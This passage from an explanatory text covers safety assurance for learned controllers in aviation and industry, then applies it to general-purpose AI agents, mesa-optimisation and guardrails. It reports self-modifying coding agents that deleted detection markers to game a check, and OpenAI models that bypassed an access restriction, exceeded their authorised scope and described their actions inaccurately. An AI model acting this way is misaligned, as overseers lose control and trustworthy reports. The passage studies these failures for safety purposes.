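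The designers could instead keep the fixed controller in charge and add a detector that switches to the adaptive one only when the aircraft stops responding as expected. If the detector gives a false alarm once in 100,000 hours, adaptation prevents at least as many crashes as it causes as long as fewer than one false alarm in 2,000 ends in a crash. Engineers could support that figure with about 6,000 crash-free false alarms, which they can stage in simulators and research aircraft. They would need about 30,000 to show that false alarms stay below aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

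This reverses the Simplex arrangement, because the complex controller now backs up the simple one. The calculation also depends on figures that engineers would have to justify. They can measure the false alarms, but to estimate how many damaged aircraft adaptation would save, they need the kind of assumptions about damage that Rushby distrusted.

### Assurance levels

Safety rules also treat each function separately. Regulators grade a function by the harm its failure could cause, and demand more evidence for higher grades. In aviation the grade is a design assurance level (DAL). The table gives the usual limits for airliners and the number of objectives software must meet under DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B.

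| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload or injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | None | None | 0 |

The probability limit applies to the failure, whatever causes it. The software's level determines how much work its developers must do. At level C, their tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, the tests must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome.

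These measures reveal little about a neural network, because a few inputs may exercise every statement and decision in the program that runs it without showing whether the weights are any good.

The level depends on the machine as well as the function. In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration suggests that level D may be appropriate for systems that could cause a small uncrewed aircraft to lose control, because the aircraft carries nobody and can do less damage.

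Industry outside aviation uses safety integrity levels (SIL), which run from 1 to 4. A function that acts only in emergencies must fail less than once in every 10 times it is needed at SIL 1, and less than once in every 10,000 at SIL 4.

### Learned and learning AI in aviation

The FAA separates "learned AI", which stays the same in service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. Developers can assess a learned system before release and use data from service to train a new version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. The agency accepts that this limits how often developers can update the system.

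Nobody can approve each version of a learning AI, so developers would have to assure the learning process itself. The FAA gives this work a lower priority and expects it to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. In 2024, the FAA thought that methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

Engineers cannot follow all of the usual procedure even for a frozen network. They normally derive detailed requirements from general ones and trace each down to the code, but the FAA points out that they cannot do this for thousands of weights that an algorithm has chosen. They also find it hard to analyse the effects of each possible failure, because they may not be able to identify the abnormal behaviour in advance.

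Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing a common procedure, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a set of slides from August 2025, limits the first issue to non-adaptive systems trained by supervised learning, in which every example comes with a correct answer. Developers may not use the procedure above level C. The committee says it set this limit because the technology is new, and that it excludes learning in operation to reduce risk.

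The gate-detection network in the Delft racing drone learned from marked images, so a similar detector could fall within the draft's scope at level C or below. The drone's control network would fall outside it because it learned from rewards, even though its weights are also fixed. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover reinforcement learning in a later issue.

The draft has taken longer than planned. An earlier version received about 1,800 comments. The committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due by 30 June 2027. Regulators are likely to accept the published standard as a way to show that a product meets their rules, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks.

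The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set similar limits in a concept paper of March 2024. It said it would initially accept no learned component that included level A or B items. It would accept unsupervised learning, in which the training examples come without correct answers, only at level D.

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that these cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work under their oversight. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation.

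On 3 June 2026, EASA released a new version of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The additions listed in EASA (2026) include reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (in which a program reasons from explicit knowledge), and operations where the responsible person is remote or absent. Developers who train a flight controller by reinforcement learning now have draft guidance to discuss with the agency, but the concept paper is not law and there is no established route to approval.

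Learned components limited to level C may still be used in some dangerous functions. If a catastrophe requires two independent components to fail, ARP4754A, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, lets designers develop one to level A and the other to level C. A level A monitor and backup might then supervise a level C network.

How far regulators would accept this is uncertain. In its 2024 paper, EASA ruled out lowering the level of items inside an AI component until it had more experience. The FAA lists run-time assurance as a research topic, and asks why designers would not use the backup all the time if they can guarantee it is safe. The usual answer is that the backup performs worse.

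### IEC 61508 and artificial intelligence

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of software design techniques. The table makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The standard is sometimes quoted as if it advised against all AI, but this entry covers only fault correction.

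The technique uses AI to predict faults, correct them and limit their effects while a system runs. The standard's explanation describes rules that engineers derive from the specification, which resembles an expert system of the 1980s more than a neural network. A network that recognises people near a robot arm performs the safety function itself rather than correcting faults, so this line does not cover it. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban. Developers who use the technique should explain why in their safety plan and agree the reasons with an assessor.

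The next line of the table, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same ratings. It covers systems that move their work to other hardware after a fault, but not a controller that only retunes its gains. Such systems are closer to the self-modifying systems at the far end of the adaptability scale.

IEC 61508 is more useful for machines like the lift. Designers can leave the ordinary control system outside the safety requirements if separate safety functions protect against its failures. They may not then claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours for the control system, however well it has performed. This suits a learned controller, because the safety case relies little on it working correctly.

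Developers who want to use a network for the safety function itself have less guidance to follow. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, notes that AI methods differ greatly from those in conventional safety standards, and that developers will have to close the gap with alternative safety arguments.

ISO and IEC began to address this in a technical report of January 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

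- Class I, which developers can handle with existing safety standards.
- Class II, which existing standards do not fully cover, but for which suitable additional methods are available.
- Class III, for which nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods.

The report also grades how a system uses AI. The highest grade is for AI that can make decisions within a safety function. A lower grade is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, such as the lift dispatcher that wears out the door locks. The lowest is for AI that designers have separated so well that it has no effect on safety.

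A technical report can only provide information. ISO and IEC planned its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. Assessors could then check a product against the requirements.

### Approving changes in advance

Aviation regulators want to see each new version of a learned system before it enters service. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of medical devices an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. Congress authorized these plans in 2022, and in December 2024 the FDA published final guidance on using them for AI.

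The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the procedure for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the procedure and the device keeps its intended use.

The maker of a network that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it for new models of scanner. The maker might promise to release a new version only if it finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a separate set of test scans and does no worse than the old version on existing scanners. If a version fails, the old one stays in use. The maker could not use this plan to add tumour detection, because that is a different use.

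The FDA thus decides beforehand what evidence each update will need. This lets makers correct known weaknesses faster, but it also relies more heavily on the test. Suppose each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a maker tests 20 of them on the same scans, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The procedure therefore has to control how often makers reuse their test data.

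The approach suits devices whose developers can measure performance on a few thousand cases and whose results a doctor can check. It would transfer easily to the lift dispatcher, and perhaps to a warning system at level D. It would be little use for a level A flight controller, because no practical test before release could show that an update kept the failure rate below one per billion hours.

### Whether the rules keep out safer designs

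Critics argue that these rules can make aviation less safe. A conventional safety assessment compares a component's failures with a fixed limit, not with the accidents that happen without it. Suppose that 100 runway collisions would occur over some period, and that a learned warning system would prevent 60 of them but cause one. The system would reduce the total to 41, but it could not be used unless its developers showed in advance that the failures it causes are rare enough to meet the limit.

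Delay is also harmful when the software is already in service. If a developer needs six months to assure an update that fixes a known fault, the fault stays in use for those six months. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a survey that describes the mismatch between repeated retraining and aviation's fixed sequence of documented stages as a central obstacle to using AI. It also cites a review that found no single method of assurance sufficient at every level of criticality.

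Engineers had a similar argument about software. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety* that safety systems before the 1980s used electromechanical relays, and that many specialists doubted whether programmable controllers could replace them. They thought software was harder to understand and verify, could hide faults for years, and was so easy to modify that changes might introduce new faults. Engineers have since found acceptable ways to use programmable controllers, which diagnose their own faults better and can run safety systems too large for relays.

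The early doubts about software were reasonable, as the Therac-25 showed, and software became widely accepted with better methods and a common standard, which IEC first published in 1998. Critics can still take this history as a sign that doubts about learned components will fade too.

Regulators accept part of the criticism. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that some uses of AI improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not, but insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The FAA warns that demanding too much at low levels would keep the industry from gaining the experience it needs for higher ones. EASA likewise wants "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

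EASA may also accept an assurance level one step lower for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the June concept paper. The reduction would not apply where a failure could be catastrophic. It would help with the runway example only if the developers could show the benefit with real data, for instance by running the system on ordinary flights without displaying its warnings.

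Starting with low-risk uses is a good reply for levels C and D but a weaker one for the highest levels. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have to fly for 1,000 years without a dangerous failure to support the limit for level A. Regulators will therefore eventually have to accept some other kind of evidence or keep learned components out of level A functions.

The criticism is most convincing for emergencies like the damaged aircraft, where the existing controller has already failed. Years of routine service in harmless functions will provide little evidence of how a controller handles a missing tail. Regulators could learn more from staged failures and false alarms on research aircraft, and they can already approve these tests as experimental flights.

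## The same choice for general-purpose AI agents

A lift dispatcher can be allowed to learn in service because it can only choose a floor. The possible actions of a general-purpose AI agent cannot be listed so briefly. The agent is built around a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The model writes commands, and a surrounding program runs them, returns the results and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. The commands may search the web, run code, send messages or spend money.

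Suppose a company uses such an agent to arrange business travel. If the agent has 50 kinds of command and issues 20 commands per trip, there are about 10³⁴ possible sequences, even before counting what it writes in each message. The designers therefore struggle to say what the worst arbitrary output would be. The agent could book the wrong hotel, but it could also disclose a secret merger to a hotel clerk. Freezing the model's weights does little to keep its behavior constant, because the model also responds to the record of what it has done and read so far, much as the walking robot's frozen network responded to its recent steps.

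### Many narrow services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people can get general abilities from AI without building a general agent. Developers could combine many services, each with a bounded task, one of which could develop new services. He calls the result comprehensive AI services. In the travel example, one service would find flights, another would check them against the budget and another would draft the itinerary. If staff began to travel by train, a development service would build a new component, which people could test before using it, so no component in use would have to change itself.

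The services perform narrow tasks but may draw on broad knowledge. Drexler's example is a translation system that uses knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry. It still only translates, and its task ends when the translation is complete. Drexler expects training for quality and efficiency to concentrate all the system's computation on translating.

Drexler also separates the development of AI from its use. A finished product doesn't need the machinery for developing AI, and developers can pool the experience of many copies and test a stable product thoroughly before release. He thinks a self-transforming agent would be harder to build than a suite of services and would add little value. But he acknowledges that services could help people build dangerous agents or serve malicious users, and he says the conditions for keeping a collection of services from behaving like an agent need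 further study.

AI companies have since followed about half of this plan. They train large models centrally and release them in tested versions, but they sell the same model for many tasks, and increasingly as an agent.

### Systems that answer but do not act

Another way to limit a system is to have it only advise people and let them act. Holden Karnofsky proposed this in 2011, according to Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues against the idea. In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best on some measure. The tool then shows the calculation to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it ranks routes and the driver chooses one.

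Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern neural-network research, and his colleagues propose a far more capable tool in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. It would have no goals of its own in the world.

Removing the ability to act is not enough to achieve this, because answers can change the world too. Suppose developers reward a system for accurately forecasting whether banks will fail. A published forecast of failure may frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which makes the forecast come true. Training could then favour forecasts that cause what they predict. Bengio and colleagues would use a training objective that does not depend on the system's interactions with the world, or restrict the system to counterfactual questions. The developers could,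 for example, ask whether the bank would fail if nobody saw the forecast, then keep a random sample of forecasts secret and score only those.

Bengio and colleagues want to use the system for scientific research, for developing more advanced AI safely, and as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. This guardrail resembles run-time assurance, except that the supervisor is itself a large learned system, so engineers would have to rely on how developers trained it.

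They would also need to account for the number of actions when setting the threshold. If the guardrail allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions a day could have almost a 10% chance of causing harm each day.

### A guarantee relative to a world model

David Dalrymple and colleagues would let a system act only with a quantitative guarantee. Their *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) presents a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

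The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where it cannot be exact, it should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few. Suppose the travel agent must never let the company's account fall below £10,000. The model needs only the balance and the outstanding charges. If the balance is £50,000 and the outstanding charges could be anything up to £15,000, the model counts the full £15,000, and the verifier lets the agent spend at most £25,000.

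If the specification instead required the agent never to damage the company's reputation, the model would have to predict how customers, employees and journalists might react to anything the agent wrote. Nobody has such a model, so the proposal is easiest to apply where designers have already made the task narrow.

The guarantee is also only as reliable as the model. If the verifier calculates a one in a million chance of a violation, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, designers can only justify an upper limit of about 1% on the risk. Engineers have the same difficulty with proofs about neural networks, but a model of an economy or a society leaves out far more than a model of an aircraft.

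### Why tools might lose to agents

Branwen gives two reasons to expect that agents will displace tools. One is economic. A person who has to approve every step soon becomes the slowest part of the process. If a model takes 60 minutes to do a job and a person takes another 30 to check it, making the model ten times faster cuts the total from 90 minutes to 36, but a competitor who skips the checks finishes in 6.

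Checking may also become less useful as the system improves. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

His other reason is that a system learns and reasons better when it can choose its own actions. For example, if a fault appeared somewhere in 1,000 successive versions of a program, a system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start in the middle, discard half the remaining versions each time, and find where the fault began in 10 tests. If all the tests must be chosen in advance, it takes 999 to be sure of finding it.

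Branwen adds that an agent can always match a tool because it can choose not to act, though he recognises that it must first learn when acting is unhelpful. By the same reasoning, a flight controller with unlimited authority would never be worse than one with limited authority, but this is true only if it always uses that authority well. NASA's engineers limited the adaptive component on the Space Launch System because they did not want to depend on it always doing so. The system that searches for the faulty version needs permission only to run tests, so it could get most of the benefit of choosing its actions with very little authority.

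Another objection is that a tool could be highly capable, since language models get much of their ability from predicting fixed collections of text, which involves no choice of actions. But Branwen points out that GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents after this kind of training because agents had written the text. Developers of a non-agentic system would therefore have to control what it imitates as well as how they reward it.

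*Tools want to become agents*, a short online essay, argues that even an AI tool that only recommends plans may recommend that it be allowed to act. The AI is itself among the most useful resources available, so letting it act may be part of the most effective plan when someone asks for one. The owner can refuse, but then has to accept a less effective plan.

### The commercial value of generality

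AI companies make their systems more agentic because users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For example, a traveller with a cancelled flight would usually prefer a new booking to a list of options.

Using one system for many tasks also saves work on connecting separate services. If each of 20 services may need results from any other, there are 380 one-way connections to design, and each can lose information, as the planned trajectory did in the drone-racing experiments. A general model can keep the whole task in a single record.

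OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal general-purpose model, designed to work autonomously for very long periods, that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. This counts against Drexler's view that general agents offer no compelling value, although nobody has ruled out that a specialised mathematical system could have done the same.

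### Systems that learn to search

A general system may also acquire objectives that nobody wrote. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that internally searches possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The racing drone's model predictive controller was an optimiser, and engineers wrote its objective. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training can produce a network that is itself an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser, whose objective may differ from the one used in training.

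Their argument starts from the variety of tasks. Suppose a network will meet N kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Training can tune its behaviour for each kind, or build a general ability to search for good behaviour when a situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, where one bit halves the set of possible behaviours. The total for each situation is

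(P − f(x))/N + x

Here P is all the selection that training can do, x is the search that the network does itself, and f(x) is how much of P is needed to build that ability. Training must divide its tuning among N situations, but the network can apply all of its search to the present one. For example, suppose P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Tuning per situation | Total with search | Total without search |
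|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are two kinds of situation, but it doubles the total when there are 200. With 200 kinds, the best use of training is to build the search ability and leave out the tuning.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect training to favour compact solutions. A general method for finding a path is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze, so a network trained on one maze might learn a method that solves all mazes. Both considerations matter only if training can reach such a method. Training usually proceeds by small improvements, and a partly formed search procedure may not improve performance at all.

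A system may also learn the wrong objective. Suppose developers train a system to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so the system could learn either goal. If it later meets blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may navigate skilfully to the red objects. It would then be competently pursuing the wrong goal, whereas a driving network in an unfamiliar scene may just become unreliable.

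Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting the tasks on which developers train each system, and cite Drexler's services as a way to do this and remain competitive. They call their formula a toy model with questionable simplifications. They admit that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

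### What researchers have found since

Later experiments each support part of the argument. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied a chess network that chooses moves without an external search program. In selected positions, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. This is evidence that training can produce some form of looking ahead, though chess is a narrow task that rewards it unusually strongly.

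In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested the problem of the red door in a video game. They trained a system to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made this much less common, so the fault was easy to reduce once the researchers knew to separate collecting the coin from reaching the end.

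Neither experiment found a general agent with a hidden long-term goal. Some researchers doubt that current training would produce one, because it rewards success on tasks that last days at most and so should favour short-term aims. This argument would be weaker if agents were trained on longer tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some systems rewrite their own programs, which goes beyond searching for plans with a frozen network. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical version, the Gödel machine, which changes its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

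Their system starts with one coding agent, built on a language model with frozen weights and equipped with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent's test records go to a language model, which proposes a new feature.
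3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the first agent and by the best one.

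| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, full set | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, after a change to the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, after a change to the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

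The successful changes were ordinary engineering. For example, the agents learned to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. In one comparison, the first agent made all the modifications, and progress soon levelled off. In another, the system kept only the latest version, so a bad change held back everything after it.

The results on other models and tasks show that much of the improvement was real, but some of the measured gain came from choosing the agent that scored best on the same tasks. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used to choose among agents, but only 30.7% of the full set. A maker of medical software has the same problem when it tests many versions on the same scans and picks the best.

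In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the underlying model. Given very long input, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a test and reported the result, although it had run nothing. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks, using markers in its records to detect made-up tool use. One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Another scored 2 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers despite an instruction not to change them, so the check no longer detected the fault.

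The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and such gaming was more frequent when the functions were left visible. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, this is a failure of the training objective, not evidence of a different objective inside the agent. The score was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted, and selection favored agents that exploited the difference.

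Much of the system stayed fixed. The agents could not change the model's weights, the archive or the rule for choosing parents, and they ran in isolated environments with time limits. Zhang and colleagues report no harmful behaviour under these conditions. They suggest that future systems might keep an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

In newer systems, more of the process can change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by the promise of their whole line of descent, and Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that another successor, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. An engineer who wants to show that such a system's failures are bounded has fewer fixed parts to base the argument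 on.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI reported problems with the long-running model that had disproved the geometry conjecture. During an internal test, the user told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service. The test's instructions were to publish them on a public website, and the model followed those instead, bypassing a restriction on outside access. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and added a monitor that examines the model's whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access.

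OpenAI says that earlier models gave up when they met such restrictions, so tests with those models had shown little about how well the restriction would hold against a more persistent one. The company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that developers must also monitor models in use and be able to stop them.

Two months later, the same difficulty affected a planned OpenAI product. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex in October. In internal tests, the model tended to exceed the scope of its authorised tasks without checking back, and it sometimes described its actions inaccurately. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had also become better at finishing tasks rather than stopping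 early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

These events show that advanced systems sometimes exceed their instructions, and that greater ability to complete tasks does not eliminate the problem. They do not show that either model had an objective of its own. A model rewarded for finishing difficult tasks might exceed its instructions because doing so helps it finish.

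### How far the analogy with control engineering goes

Limits on authority also work well for AI agents. If the travel agent pays with a prepaid card that holds £2,000, it cannot spend more than that from the card, whatever the model writes. Unlike a damaged aircraft, a software agent can usually be stopped safely. The exceptions are tasks that others depend on from moment to moment and actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a message.

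Designers can reduce the time people spend approving commands by requiring approval only for irreversible ones. If a job takes 200 commands and each check takes 30 seconds, checking everything takes 100 minutes. If only 10 are irreversible, checking those takes 5 minutes. This weakens Branwen's economic argument when designers can tell in advance which commands are irreversible.

The analogy is weaker for predicting behaviour. Jain's trade-off resembles choosing a gain, since too little persistence leaves the task unfinished and too much takes the agent past its limits. But an engineer can calculate that the plant with two actuator lags stays stable up to a gain of 16.2, while no known equation gives the limit for persistence. An aircraft's response to two degrees of elevator is also much easier to predict than a person's response to an e-mail.

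Agents can also turn rare weaknesses into common failures. Suppose one sequence of commands in a million gets past a restriction. A component that fails at random would produce that sequence about once in a million attempts, so engineers could treat the restriction as highly reliable. An agent that searches for ways to finish its task may find the sequence on most attempts. Testing with random faults therefore gives no useful limit on the agent's failure rate. The Simplex argument avoids this problem only where designers can define the recoverable set. For an agent with access to the open internet, they can do this only for parts of the task.

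Zheng and colleagues would therefore not let general models control vehicles and robots directly. Engineers would also write a contract for each component, stating the conditions the component needs and the properties its output must have. The model could help draft a contract but would not be used to decide whether it is correct.

The same method could work for some office tasks. A contract for the travel agent could require flights on the right dates and within the budget, and a short program could check both. A contract would be much harder to write for an agent whose task is to increase the company's sales.
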